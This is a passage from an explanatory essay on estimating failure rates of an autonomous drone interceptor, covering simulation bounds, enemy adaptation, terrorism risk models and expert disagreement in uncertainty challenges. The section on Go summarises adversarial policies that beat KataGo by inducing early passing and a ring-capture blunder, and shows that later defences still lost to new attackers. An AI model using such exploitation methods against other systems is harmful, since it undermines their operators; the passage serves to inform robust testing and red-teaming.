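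| Largest likelihood ratio | infinite | none |

The likelihood ratio between two bell curves with different means grows without limit far out in the tail. It is about 1.5 at a margin of zero, where nearly all the wrong attacks occur, but testers could use that figure only if they already knew the shape of the curves there.

### Guarantees from simulated rollouts

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, bound a robot's failure probability from complete simulated runs, or rollouts. They assume that the runs are independent and that the simulator exactly represents both the real dynamics and the uncertainty about starting conditions and parameters. They admit these assumptions never hold exactly.

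If *k* of *n* runs fail, their bound is the largest failure probability at which *k* or fewer failures would occur with probability at least δ. With no failures, the bound is 1 − δ<sup>1/*n*</sup>, which also gave the floor for live trials. A million simulated encounters at *m* = 4 would produce about 32 wrong attacks, giving a 95% upper bound of 4.3 in 100,000.

To account for an inaccurate simulator, they assume that the real failure probability exceeds the simulated one by at most α, and add α to the bound. For pass-or-fail results, this assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion. They acknowledge that choosing α "may be challenging," and Chen and Weng note that a cautious choice directly widens the result.

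The first test of the failure bound used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that failed if its body left a normal range of heights. Each bound was calculated from 100 runs at 80% confidence, and it held in at least 80% of 1,000 repetitions. A second test changed the noise in the robot's starting state to imitate a gap between simulation and reality. The bounds kept their 80% confidence whenever the failure probability rose by no more than the allowance for that gap, which ranged from 0 to 15 percentage points. These tests are a fair check of the mathematics, but the "real" robot was simulated too. Even with no failures and no allowance, 100 runs at 80% confidence cannot give a bound below 1.6%, about 32 times the interceptor's limit.

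Their correction for choosing among several candidates is more useful to weapon testers. Suppose the testers compute a 95% bound for each of ten versions of the software and pick the version with the lowest bound. That version may just have had lucky runs, so the confidence in its bound can be as low as 60%. To restore 95%, each bound needs about 99.5% confidence. A version with no failures would then need about 10,550 runs instead of 5,990 to meet the limit.

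### Replacing a system that is already safe

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) gives a guarantee that holds however bad the simulator is. The paper's method, Dejavu, starts with a control program that already operates safely in the real environment. A candidate replacement is trained in a simulator, and Dejavu evaluates it using records of the old program's real-world operation, before the candidate acts in the real environment.

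Dejavu estimates what the candidate would have cost by reweighting recorded runs of the old program. If the candidate would take a recorded action with probability 0.6 and the old program took it with probability 0.5, that step gets a weight of 1.2. The weights along a run are multiplied together and applied to the recorded costs. Dejavu then places imaginary bets on the results, much as Chen and Weng do, and approves the candidate once an upper bound on its average cost is below the limit.

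The guarantee covers every replacement the system makes. Tangri and Calliess allow a 2.5% chance that the starting program is unsafe and a 7.5% chance that at least one later approval is wrong. They divide the 7.5% among the tests in shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which never add up to more than 1 however many tests are run. When a test approves its candidate, its share is added to that of the next test.

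Products of weights can grow very large (fifty steps with a weight of 1.2 each give about 9,100), so Dejavu caps them. The guarantee holds only if the cap never takes effect, because capping makes a candidate's estimated loss too low. The cap took effect in all three experiments, removing on average 20%, 8% and 2% of the total weight.

The three experimental tasks were running a robot under a speed limit, steering a robot past hazards to a goal, and crossing a small grid of icy tiles. In each, the "real" environment was a second simulator with different settings, such as stronger motors. Over 20 training runs per task, Dejavu stayed within its guarantee and earned more reward than the other safe methods. It used an average of 9.57 million, 8.65 million and 0.80 million steps of "real" data per training run, or roughly 8,000 to 9,600 episodes. Tangri and Calliess identify this need for data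 as the method's main limitation.

A guarantee against a rare failure would require even more records. Suppose the records come from an older interceptor in service, and each encounter is scored 1 for a wrong attack and 0 otherwise. With the cap and first-test allowance from the experiments, a candidate would need about 43,000 recorded encounters to pass at a limit of 5 wrong attacks in 10,000, even if it never attacked wrongly. The old interceptor would also have to vary its actions at random, since its records can't show the result of an action it never takes. Few commanders would accept a weapon that sometimes chooses at random whether to attack.

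### What "distribution-free" leaves assumed

"Distribution-free" means only that a guarantee assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. Conformal prediction and the rollout bounds still need an assumption about how simulation relates to reality, which Dejavu replaces with an assumption about a system that is already safe. The methods also assume that real conditions stay fixed. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) states this explicitly for standard weighting, which assumes that the new distribution does not respond to the data, an assumption that would fail if an enemy studied the weapon and adapted.

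A few failure-free live trials can't establish that the total variation distance between simulation and reality is small enough, because the number of trials limits how small a bound they can prove. To show that the distance is within the interceptor's limit, testers would need at least 5,990 live trials, the same number they used simulation to avoid.

The assumption therefore has to come from engineering knowledge, and engineers can most easily argue about it as a limit on the error in the simulated margin. Suppose they show that this error is never more than 0.5. At *m* = 4 the bound is then Φ(−3.5), or 2.3 in 10,000, and the interceptor meets its failure limit with no assumption about the shape of the real curve. But if they can show this for only 999 encounters in 1,000, the bound rises to 12 in 10,000. The bound stays within the failure limit only if the error exceeds 0.5 in fewer than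 3 encounters in 10,000, and a few dozen live trials would almost certainly include none of those encounters.

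## What happens to the bounds when an enemy adapts?

Every bound so far assumes that dangerous conditions occur at a fixed rate. If sun glare affects one encounter in 1,000, it adds little to the interceptor's failure probability. But an enemy that learns that glare confuses the camera can send its drones only when the sun is low. The crew will then switch the interceptor on mostly at those hours, and glare may affect half of its encounters with protected aircraft. An enemy can also lower the recognition margin indirectly, by making its drones imitate light aircraft. The defenders may then retune the software to attack more readily, which puts real light aircraft at greater risk.

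An enemy's choice doesn't fit either of the usual categories. It isn't aleatory, because an enemy, unlike the weather, may change its plans when it learns what has been predicted or how the weapon works. It isn't an ordinary epistemic uncertainty either, because there may be no fixed fact to discover until the enemy has seen the weapon, and the enemy can change its mind later. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, divide the problem into aleatory uncertainty about the outcome once both sides have acted, epistemic uncertainty about the enemy's aims, resources and beliefs, and concept uncertainty about how the enemy makes decisions. For example, the enemy might calculate its best option, repeat whatever worked last month, or choose at random.

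### Three ways to treat the enemy's choice

Let *a* be the amount by which a countermeasure lowers the margin. The failure probability then depends on the enemy's action as well as on *m*:

$$p(m,a)=\Phi(a-m).$$

Suppose the enemy has one countermeasure, which lowers the margin by up to 1. Testers can average over the enemy's actions, take the worst action in a stated set *A*, or predict the action that serves the enemy best:

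$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,p(m,a),\qquad \max_{a\in A}p(m,a),\qquad p\big(m,a^*(m)\big).$$

Here π(*a*) is the probability that the enemy takes action *a*, and *a*\*(*m*) is its best response to a weapon with mean margin *m*. The prediction requires assumptions about what the enemy wants. Suppose it values a wrong attack at 200 times the cost of using the countermeasure once, and that it knows *m*. At *m* = 3, full use of the countermeasure raises the failure probability by about 0.021, which is worth 4.3 times the cost, so the enemy uses it. At *m* = 4, the increase is 0.0013, worth about a quarter of the cost, so the enemy doesn't use it.

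| Treatment of the enemy | Failure probability at *m* = 4 | Failure probability at *m* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 3.2 in 100,000 | 1.35 in 1,000 |
| Average, with full use in one encounter in ten | 1.6 in 10,000 | 3.5 in 1,000 |
| Worst case | 1.35 in 1,000 | 2.3 in 100 |
| Prediction, with a wrong attack worth 200 times the cost | 3.2 in 100,000 | 2.3 in 100 |

In the worst case, the upper end of the failure interval rises from 1.35 in 1,000 to 2.3 in 100, about 45 times the limit of 5 in 10,000. The lower end rises to nearly three times the limit, so the weapon exceeds the limit at every value of *m* from 3 to 4. Testers who expect the enemy to use the countermeasure every time therefore don't need to estimate *m* more precisely.

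The average is accurate only if π is, and a record of one use in ten may come from a period when the enemy was still experimenting. The prediction depends instead on the ratio of the value of a wrong attack to the cost of the countermeasure, which the testers are unlikely to know well. At *m* = 3, the prediction jumps by a factor of 17 when that ratio passes 47.

### The dispute over terrorism models

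Terrorism analysts argued about the same choice in the 2000s. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a computer model that ranked 28 biological agents by the risk of a terrorist attack. Experts supplied a probability for each step of an attack, including the terrorists' choice of agent and target, much as engineers do for accidents at a nuclear reactor. In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council advised DHS not to base decisions on the model until its flaws were corrected. The committee wrote that for decisions this complex, the probability that an adversary will choose an action "should be an output of analysis, not an input."

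*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), a journal commentary by five committee members, gives the example of the attacks of September 11, 2001. Before the attacks, experts using such a model would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda's choosing the World Trade Center as a target and airliners as a weapon, and multiplying these together would have made the risk look insignificant. This example is weaker than it looks, since rare events should get small probabilities. The better objection is that the experts' probabilities stay the same when the defences change, while terrorists look for whatever the new defences leave exposed.

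DHS commissioned a reply from Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, which is attached to its technical review, DHS (2008). They agreed that terrorists adapt, but proposed estimating attack probabilities for the current defences and re-estimating them whenever the defences change. They also polled seven risk experts. Five agreed that probabilistic risk analysis is useful for assessing terrorism risk, and the other two wanted to supplement it with other methods. The questions were about the approach in general, and some of the experts may not have known the DHS model, so the poll is poor evidence that that model was sound.

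*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) argues that an estimate can change the behaviour it is meant to predict. Suppose analysts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attackers learn the ranking. If they avoid the top two as well defended and the bottom two as unlikely to work, they will choose the third, which makes the ranking wrong. If they choose whichever attack the analysts think most likely to succeed, the ranking comes true because the attackers followed it, and a random ranking would have predicted their choice just as well.

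Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In Brown and Cox's main example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths to 100,000 at one target, or to 200,000 at each of the two. If the attackers know no more than the defender, they choose B. Defending B heavily then saves 540,000 lives on average, and defending both lightly saves 480,000. If the attackers can find out beforehand whether B will work, and switch to A when it won't, defending B still saves 540,000, but defending both saves 576,000. The defender's best choice changes even without any new information about either target on the defender's side.

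A record of past attacks can mislead for the same reason. In another of their invented examples, 46% of A attacks succeeded, compared with 11% of B attacks. But elite attackers had made most of the A attacks, and ordinary attackers nearly all of the B attacks. In both groups, B succeeded about twice as often as A. Strengthening the defences against A would push both groups toward B, the more effective attack. Similarly, an interceptor's service record could hide a weakness if the enemy's best units have rarely used the tactic that exploits it.

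These examples show that an analysis has to include what the enemy might learn. Probabilities are still useful, and Brown and Cox use them to calculate the lives saved. In a reply to Ezell, Brown and Cox warn that asking analysts to allow for the terrorists' knowledge may be worse than useless when the terrorists know things the analysts don't. They recommend listing the probabilities that could result from what the enemy might know, then choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss across that list. Ezell and von Winterfeldt's proposal to re-estimate after each change is reasonable for a defence that officials can adjust every year. It is less helpful for deciding whether to field a weapon, because the first evidence of the enemy's response may be a wrong attack.

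### Adversarial risk analysis

Adversarial risk analysis keeps probabilities for the enemy's actions but derives them from a model of the enemy's decision. According to *Insider threat modeling* (2019), David Ríos Insua and colleagues proposed it in 2009 to address the shortcomings of both game theory and conventional risk analysis. One of its developers, David Banks, had served on the 2008 committee. For a weapon that the enemy can observe before responding, it has four steps:

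1. List the enemy's options and what it might gain or lose from each.
2. Assign probability distributions to the gains, costs and beliefs that are unknown.
3. Draw one set of values, work out the enemy's best option, and repeat many times.
4. Use the share of draws in which the enemy picks an option as the probability of that option.

Suppose the interceptor's testers think that the enemy values a wrong attack at between 10 and 1,000 times the cost of the countermeasure, and they spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that 10 to 100 is as likely as 100 to 1,000. The enemy then uses the countermeasure with probability 67% at *m* = 3 and 6% at *m* = 4, which gives failure probabilities of 1.6 in 100 and 1.1 in 10,000. Unlike a fixed attack probability, the probability that the enemy uses the countermeasure falls as the weapon improves, because a better weapon makes the countermeasure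 less worthwhile.

The result still depends on a distribution that the testers chose with little evidence. If they had put the ratio between 10 and 40, the model would predict that the enemy never uses the countermeasure. The average also hides a shared risk, as it did with *m*. At *m* = 3, the average failure probability is 1.6 in 100, but no fleet has that probability. There is a 67% chance that the whole fleet has a failure probability of 2.3 in 100 and a 33% chance that it has one of 1.35 in 1,000.

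Banks and colleagues criticise ordinary game theory for assuming that each side knows the other's beliefs, and for recommending expensive protection against the most damaging action even though opponents are often less ruthless or calculating. Their method can mix several theories of the enemy, for instance by giving a one-third chance each to an enemy that seeks an equilibrium, one that acts without strategy, and one that responds to a defender it believes has no strategy. They admit that all of these methods take significant effort. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026) uses their approach to route a convoy through a city during an insurgency. It reports that the convoy gained an advantage in a designed experiment, but the opponent there had perfect knowledge of the payoffs and costs, which a real enemy has to learn.

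### Evidence from Ukraine and from Go

The war in Ukraine shows how quickly a measured success rate can go out of date. Satellite-guided shells and bombs supplied by the United States hit their targets much less often after Russian forces jammed their guidance signals. The weapons were the same, but their earlier accuracy had been measured at a level of jamming that the enemy could change.

The board game Go provides a more controlled experiment. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program to beat it, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacking program had access to KataGo's response to any position but not to its weights. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings by getting KataGo to blunder,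 but it didn't play well in general and lost to amateurs.

The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early. After a new rule prevented this, a second attacker learned to get KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captured the ring. Human experts could copy this trick without a computer. Ordinary games had not revealed a weakness this severe, so a failure rate measured against ordinary opponents would have been accurate for those opponents but useless for predicting how KataGo would perform against the second attacker.

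Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. For the first, KataGo's developer had added examples of the ring attack to the program's training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. For the third, they built a program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

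| Defence | Search steps per move by the defended program | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of the ring attack, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Examples of the ring attack, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help. The program that had trained for nine rounds beat all the attackers from earlier rounds. One new attacker won 81% of games against it when the program searched 512 steps per move, but 4% when the program searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues could defend against any fixed attack with few resources, but not against an attacker that trained against the finished program. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, a 2025 position paper, describes a similar cycle elsewhere in machine learning, where each defence tends to stop particular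 attacks and then someone finds a new one.

The interceptor would be harder for an enemy to exploit than a Go program in one way, because the enemy can't run thousands of trials against it without capturing a copy or building a good imitation. It may be easier to exploit in other ways, because the enemy can change the shape, heat and movement of what the camera sees, whereas a Go player can make only legal moves. Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because it seemed unusually favourable for building a robust program.

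### Allowing for adaptation in a test report

Testers can't predict every enemy response, but they can state which responses a bound covers. They should also specify each countermeasure's maximum strength and when the enemy can choose it. Suppose smoke causes a wrong attack in 1% of encounters and decoys cause one in a different 1%. An enemy that must choose one of them beforehand can cause failures in 1% of encounters, while one that brings both and chooses after seeing the situation can cause failures in 2%.

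*Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) uses the second, stricter definition, in which adversarial risk is the probability that at least one action in the stated set causes an error. The paper calculates upper and lower bounds on this risk from the training data alone, with almost no assumptions about the data's distribution. The proofs cover prediction methods trained by certain kinds of optimisation, not arbitrary neural networks. They also assume that the enemy's actions start from cases drawn from the same source as the training data, so the gap between simulation and reality remains a separate problem.

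Live trials of each countermeasure are expensive. If the interceptor completes ten trials without a failure against each of three countermeasures, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability is 25.9% for whichever one the enemy chooses. Thirty trials without a failure in randomly chosen conditions gave a bound of 9.5%, but that bound does not hold if the enemy selects the conditions.

An opposing team can look for countermeasures missing from the list. The National Academies' edition of the 2008 report recommends exercises in which a "red team" tries to win for the adversary. The Go results suggest that such a team should attack the final version of the software, because withstanding old attacks was little evidence that a program would withstand new ones. Wang and colleagues note that a successful attack gives only a lower bound on how exploitable a program is, so the worst failure rate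 the team finds may be well below the worst one possible. Testers should therefore report what access the team had and how long it searched.

The bound also needs an expiry date. The National Research Council's committee believed that after a first terrorist attack all the model's assumptions would change and the old analysis would no longer apply. Suppose the testers have established that *m* is 3.5 for the interceptor. The failure probability is 2.3 in 10,000 without the countermeasure and 6.2 in 1,000 with it. The average of the two, weighted by the chance that the enemy is using the countermeasure, exceeds the limit once that chance is above 4.5%. If the enemy has a 2% chance of starting to use it each month, the average exceeds the limit in the third month.

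Because the monthly rate is a guess, the bound should expire early after events such as the capture of an interceptor, a software update or a sudden drop in the logged margins. Operators can detect a countermeasure much sooner from the margins than from failures. If the countermeasure lowers every margin by 1, averaging the margins from 11 encounters gives a 95% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one wrong attack, operators would have to wait for about 480 encounters, during which they should expect three wrong attacks. Monitoring the logged margins detects only countermeasures that affect them.

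Testers should report separate intervals with and without adaptation. For the interceptor, the interval is 3.2 in 100,000 to 1.35 in 1,000 without the countermeasure, and 1.35 in 1,000 to 2.3 in 100 if the enemy uses it fully every time. A single range of 3.2 in 100,000 to 2.3 in 100 would hide that the weapon may meet the limit in the first case but can't in the second.

### Can the worst case be made as bad as anyone likes?

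A worst-case bound is useless if the set of countermeasures has no limit, because anyone who wants to block a weapon can then imagine an enemy clever enough to make it fail. At *m* = 3, for example, a countermeasure that lowers the margin by 2 produces wrong attacks in 16% of encounters, and one that lowers it by 3 produces them in half.

People can, however, argue about the contents of a stated set. Campi and colleagues let users calculate the risk for sets of different strengths, and the interceptor's testers can do the same by reporting the strongest countermeasure the weapon can tolerate. At *m* = 4, the weapon meets the limit until the margin falls by 0.71. At *m* = 3.5, it can tolerate a fall of only 0.21, and at *m* = 3 it exceeds the limit even without enemy action. Engineers can then test whether smoke or a decoy that the enemy could field lowers the margin by that much, without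 having to guess how likely the enemy is to try it.

Physical limits help most with countermeasures that need power, weight or money. For example, a jammer on a small drone can produce only so much power. Physical limits help less with tricks that exploit a software flaw, such as the ring attack on KataGo, which used only legal moves. For such flaws, the testers have no physical reason to set a maximum of 1, or any other number, and the bound covers only the tricks that the opposing team had the time and access to find.

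## How wide are the ranges that expert teams obtain?

The interceptor's intervals depend on invented numbers. Analysts of a real system must choose such numbers from limited data, and two sets of public exercises show how much their answers can differ. Sandia National Laboratories ran one in 2014, giving every team the same measurements and simulator.

The problem concerned a fictional company, MysteryLiquid, that stores liquid under pressure in 450 tanks. No tank had ever failed, but one exceeded a specification in a routine safety test. The teams had to predict the probability that the stress in a tank's wall would exceed the strength of the metal, judge whether that probability was below 1 in 1,000, and advise the company whether to replace the tanks. *The 2014 Sandia V&V Challenge Workshop and the ASME VV&UQ Journal* (Hu, 2015) lists the predictions without naming the teams.

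| Group | Predicted failure probability | Against the limit of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7.5 in 1,000 | Above |
| B | 6.8 in 1,000 | Above |
| C | 0 to 3.4 in 1,000 | On both sides |
| D | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, with 99% confidence | Below |
| E | 0, with low confidence in the simulation | Below |
| F | None, because the data were too poor | Unknown |

The figures from groups A and D differ by a factor of 15 trillion. A poster on the same workshop, Hu, in *The 2014 Sandia V&V Challenge Workshop*, counts seven responses and reports that the participants split between replacing the tanks, keeping them and making no decision. (Ten groups presented, according to Hu, Carnes and Orient, in *Introduction*, so the table may leave some out.)

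The disagreement looks smaller when expressed as a safety margin. On a bell curve, group A's figure puts the average stress 2.4 standard deviations below the strength, and group D's puts it 8.0 below. These margins differ by a factor of about three, but the failure probabilities differ by a factor of 15 trillion because the tail of a bell curve shrinks so quickly. Sandia had supplied only ten measurements of the metal's strength, too few to show whether a bell curve still holds eight standard deviations out.

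*Summary of the 2014 Sandia V&V Challenge Workshop* (Schroeder, Hu and colleagues, 2016) also found significant differences in how the teams approached every stage of the analysis. Mullins and Mahadevan, in *Bayesian Uncertainty Integration for Model Calibration, Validation, and Prediction*, arrived at 7.5 in 1,000, the same figure as group A. They used Bayes' rule to fit the tanks' properties to some of the tests and compared the fitted simulator with the rest. Its average reliability score was only about 0.4 out of 1, so they gave the fitted properties a weight of 0.4 and gave the other 0.6 to wider distributions centred on the manufacturer's figures, with a spread taken from guidance for US building codes. They also assumed that properties vary between tanks about as much as between spots on one tank. They warn that their answer is very sensitive to these assumptions and that nobody should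 trust it before checking them.

Other teams focused on different parts of the problem. *ASME V&V challenge problem* describes how one team used surrogate models to reduce the number of simulator runs, then rated the simulator's credibility on a standard scale. In *Economic Analysis of Model Validation for a Challenge Problem*, Paez, Paez and colleagues asked whether the company should pay for a detailed model, test more tanks, or carry on without doing either.

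### The Virginia Tech analysis

Group C's interval came from a team, based mainly at Virginia Tech, that included Roy and Oberkampf and used their framework. In *Probability Bounds Analysis Applied to the Sandia Verification and Validation Challenge Problem*, Choudhary, Voyles and colleagues (2016) begin with the weaknesses of the evidence. They say the data came from six of the 450 tanks, but the tests they list involve seven. All ten strength measurements came from the one tank that had exceeded the specification. The tests measured how far the tank walls moved under load, but not stress. The simulator left out the rounded ends of the tanks and couldn't represent a wall of uneven thickness.

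The simulator had eight uncertain inputs. The team represented the liquid's height and composition as intervals, and treated pressure, length and one material property as random. For stiffness, wall thickness and radius, they used bell curves whose means could lie anywhere in a stated interval. They ran nested Monte Carlo with 50 outer samples and 200 inner samples for each, a total of 10,000 runs. Because 200 samples are too few to estimate probabilities below about 1 in 200, they fitted smooth curves to the edges of the resulting p-box to extend it into the tail.

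Next the team widened the box to allow for two kinds of simulator error. The allowance for numerical error lowered the stress by up to 24.1%, and the allowance for model-form error ran from −1,878 to +4,067 pounds per square inch (psi). To get the model-form allowance, the team converted measured wall movements into ten stress values and compared these with the simulation, using a version of the area metric that treats errors in each direction separately. The converted values were higher than the simulated ones by 2,210 psi on average, and the team multiplied the gap by a safety factor because it had only ten values. The comparison is flawed because the formula for converting movement into stress came from 125 runs of the same simulator. If the simulator has that relationship wrong, the converted values contain the same error and the comparison can't detect it.

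The final interval for the failure probability was 0 to 3.4 in 1,000. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that one could read this as showing the tanks may be safe. They call the tanks unsafe because the company requires a probability below 1 in 1,000, and their evidence could not rule out a probability as high as 3.4 in 1,000.

### Which allowance decided the verdict?

Numerical error was the largest source of uncertainty about the stress. The simulator divides the tank into a mesh of small pieces, and finer meshes are more accurate but take longer to run.

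| Mesh | Processor hours per run | Numerical allowance on stress |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 12 | 31.2% |
| Medium (used for the prediction) | 105 | 24.1% |
| Fine | 1,100 | 17.0% |
| Finest | 10,200 | 11.3% |

On the medium mesh, the 10,000 runs took 1.05 million processor hours, and on the finest they would have taken 102 million. These times are notional, because Sandia supplied a quick substitute for the full simulator. The allowance was also large because the team tripled its error estimate when the results did not converge regularly as the mesh became finer.

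Finer meshes always gave lower stresses, so the allowance extended the box only toward lower stress, the safe direction. The lower end of the failure interval was already zero, so removing this allowance, the largest source of uncertainty about the stress, would have left the interval unchanged. Buying more computing to repeat the runs on the finest mesh might have helped a little, since by the team's own error estimates it would have given stresses about 4% lower.

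The team published the parameters of its fitted curves, so we can repeat the last step of the calculation, changing one allowance at a time.

| Change to the analysis | Upper end of the failure interval |
|---|---|
| None | 3.4 in 1,000 |
| Remove the numerical allowance | 3.4 in 1,000 |
| Fix the mean strength at the manufacturer's 45,000 psi | 2.2 in 1,000 |
| Keep the model-form allowance but drop its safety factor | 1.2 in 1,000 |
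| Remove the model-form allowance | 0.3 in 1,000 |

The model-form allowance decided the verdict, and better tests of real tanks would have done more to reduce it than faster computers.

The verdict also depended on how the team read the failure probability off its chart. They drew the worst-case curve for the chance that stress exceeds a given level and the worst-case curve for the chance that strength falls below it, and took the height at which the two cross. At the crossing, near 39,450 psi, both chances are 3.4 in 1,000. But a tank fails only if its stress exceeds its own strength. If stress and strength are independent, as Paez and colleagues assume for the same tanks, the probability of that is

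$$P(\text{fail})=\int F_Y(s)\,f_S(s)\,ds,$$

where *F<sub>Y</sub>*(*s*) is the chance that the strength is below *s* and *f<sub>S</sub>* is the density of the stress. With the team's own worst-case curves, this comes to about 0.18 in 1,000, less than a fifth of the limit. With every allowance left in place, the tanks would have passed.

The assumption that stress and strength are independent may not hold, because corrosion could both thin a tank's wall, which raises the stress, and weaken the metal. If nothing is known about how stress and strength are related, the same two curves allow a failure probability of up to about 6.3 in 1,000. The choice between replacing 450 tanks and keeping them could therefore depend on the effects of corrosion, and Choudhary and colleagues note that the company had provided no information on these.

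### NASA's uncertainty challenges

In January 2013, NASA's Langley Research Center invited more than 100 experts to analyse a computer model of a scaled-down test aircraft, and eleven groups accepted. *The NASA Langley Multidisciplinary Uncertainty Quantification Challenge*, by Crespo, Kenny and Giesy, set five tasks, from describing the uncertainties to redesigning the system. The unknowns included damage to the aircraft's controls. The flight control system failed if it broke any of its requirements, such as staying stable or following the pilot's commands.

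The exercise tested how much new information helps. Each team computed a range for the failure probability, ranked the unknowns by importance and chose four of 17 parameters to learn more about. NASA then supplied narrower descriptions of those four, and the team repeated the calculation. *The NASA Langley UQ Challenge* (Crespo, 2016) reports a considerable spread in the results. The chart of the teams' failure ranges has a scale from 0 to 1 before the new information and from 0 to 0.8 after it, which suggests that at least one range stayed extremely wide. For a second measure, the system's average performance, the scale shrinks from 50 to 4, so the information may have narrowed those ranges much more.

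The teams also ranked the unknowns quite differently, so they did not all ask NASA for the same four parameters. Their later ranges therefore differ partly because the teams had different information. The same problem can arise in weapon testing, where testers who misjudge which unknown matters will use their live trials to study the wrong one.

A narrow range did not mean that the analysis was good. Teams used from 100 to 10,000 samples in the loop for random variation. Those that used too few missed a second peak in the distribution of the system's performance and reported an average that was too low. Crespo also warns that each team's early choices about calibration and ranking affect everything it calculates afterward. The teams' methods differed from the first step. Safta, Sargsyan and colleagues, in *Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Model Calibration, Validation, and Risk Analysis*,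 fitted the unknown parameters by Bayesian methods, while others compared cumulative curves.

NASA later set a second challenge on choosing a design under uncertainty. The third, described in *The NASA and DNV Challenge on Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Agrell, Crespo and colleagues, 2025), is closer to weapon testing. DNV is a Norwegian company that assesses the safety of ships and industrial plants. Teams got a simulator and a limited number of observations from a "real" system, made at control settings they chose. They then had to find settings that kept the failure probability below 1 in 1,000, and below 1 in 10,000, for every value of the unknowns they had not ruled out. The organisers asked teams for the lowest and highest failure probability of each design, and whether they thought the data had been sufficient.

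### Finding the source of the width

Two of the eleven teams in the first NASA challenge ranked the unknowns by fixing one at a time and recording how much the range shrank. We can do the same for the interceptor, whose mean margin *m* lies between 3 and 4 and whose simulator may be wrong by up to 0.5 in either direction.

| What the testers establish | Real mean margin | Wrong attacks per 10,000 | Reduction in width |
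|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 to 4.5 | 0.03 to 62 | None |
| The discrepancy is 0 | 3 to 4 | 0.3 to 13.5 | 79% |
| *m* is 3.5 | 3 to 4 | 0.3 to 13.5 | 79% |
| *m* is 3 | 2.5 to 3.5 | 2.3 to 62 | 4% |
| *m* is 4 | 3.5 to 4.5 | 0.03 to 2.3 | 96% |

Fixing *m* at 3.5 removes 79% of the width, and so does fixing the discrepancy at zero. The shares add up to more than 100% because the worst case requires both errors, so removing either one prevents it. A report that attributed "79% of the uncertainty" to *m* would be correct but could lead an official to think that only 21% came from everything else.

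The reduction also depends on the value of *m* that the testers find. If it is 3, the interval will be almost as wide as before, despite the money spent on the study. The testers can't know *m* in advance, so they should calculate the reduction at several possible values before choosing a study.

They should then recalculate it after each result. Crespo recommends refining unknowns one at a time, and the interceptor shows why. If *m* is 4, the weapon meets its limit of 5 in 10,000 even with the worst discrepancy, so further work on the simulator can't change the conclusion. If *m* is 3, the weapon can meet the limit only if the simulator understates the margin by at least 0.29. Testers who funded both studies at the start might waste half the money.

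The work needed to reduce each uncertainty also matters. If the testers also use a surrogate that may be wrong by 0.2, the upper end rises to 107 in 10,000. Removing the surrogate error cuts the width by 42%, compared with 76% for establishing that *m* is 3.5 or that the discrepancy is zero. But it requires only more simulator runs, whereas measuring the discrepancy requires live trials. The upper end matters as well as the width. In the tank analysis, the numerical allowance contributed the most width but had no effect on whether the tanks passed.

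### Ignorance or method?

Crespo gives three reasons why a range may be too wide to use: the method is conservative, too much is unknown, or the design isn't robust enough. More evidence fixes only the second. To identify the first, an analyst can check whether the range would change if the method changed but the facts stayed the same. The tank team's range did change when its crossing-point rule was replaced. The upper end moved from 3.4 in 1,000 to somewhere between 0.18 and 6.3 in 1,000, depending on what one assumes about dependence. The safety factor on the model-form allowance is harder to classify, because it is a convention but also accounts for ignorance about what an eleventh measurement would have shown.

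To find out where such differences come from, Sandia researchers later interviewed analysts as they worked (Glickman and Romero, 2017, *Analyst-to-Analyst Variability in Simulation-Based Prediction*). They gave the analysts measurements of how far four beams bent under a load and asked for the probability that a beam would bend beyond a threshold, which none of the four had done. One analyst, a statistician, refused to assume any shape for the distribution and scored each beam as pass or fail. With four passes, the formula used earlier for live trials with no failures gives a 90% upper bound of about 44% on the probability of failure.

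Two engineers assumed a bell curve and reported much lower upper bounds. Glickman and Romero attribute the large discrepancy essentially to that assumption, which they trace to the engineers' training. They observe that experts in exercises like these often give ranges that exclude one another's estimates. At least one of two such ranges must be wrong, and a decision maker who had hired only one of the experts would not have learned of the conflict.

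Some of the 44% comes from the method, because pass-or-fail scoring discards the measurements. The rest reflects ignorance of the curve's shape, which the engineers removed by assuming one. After seeing the statistician's answer, one of the engineers thought it would be sensible to try the statistician's method first. If its bound is low enough for a decision, the analyst needs no further assumptions. If it isn't, the difference between the two bounds shows how much of the apparent certainty depends on the assumed curve. For the interceptor, after 100 trials without a wrong attack, the bound was 295 wrong attacks in 10,000 with pass-or-fail scoring and 4.8 with the assumed curve.

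### From tanks to target recognition

The tank problem was easier than target recognition. It had eight uncertain inputs, and Choudhary and colleagues found that two of them, wall thickness and radius, accounted for nearly all the variation in the maximum stress. Engineers have also studied pressurised cylinders for generations. Experts still disagreed by a factor of 15 trillion, so there is little reason to expect closer agreement about a camera that has to tell an air ambulance from a drone.

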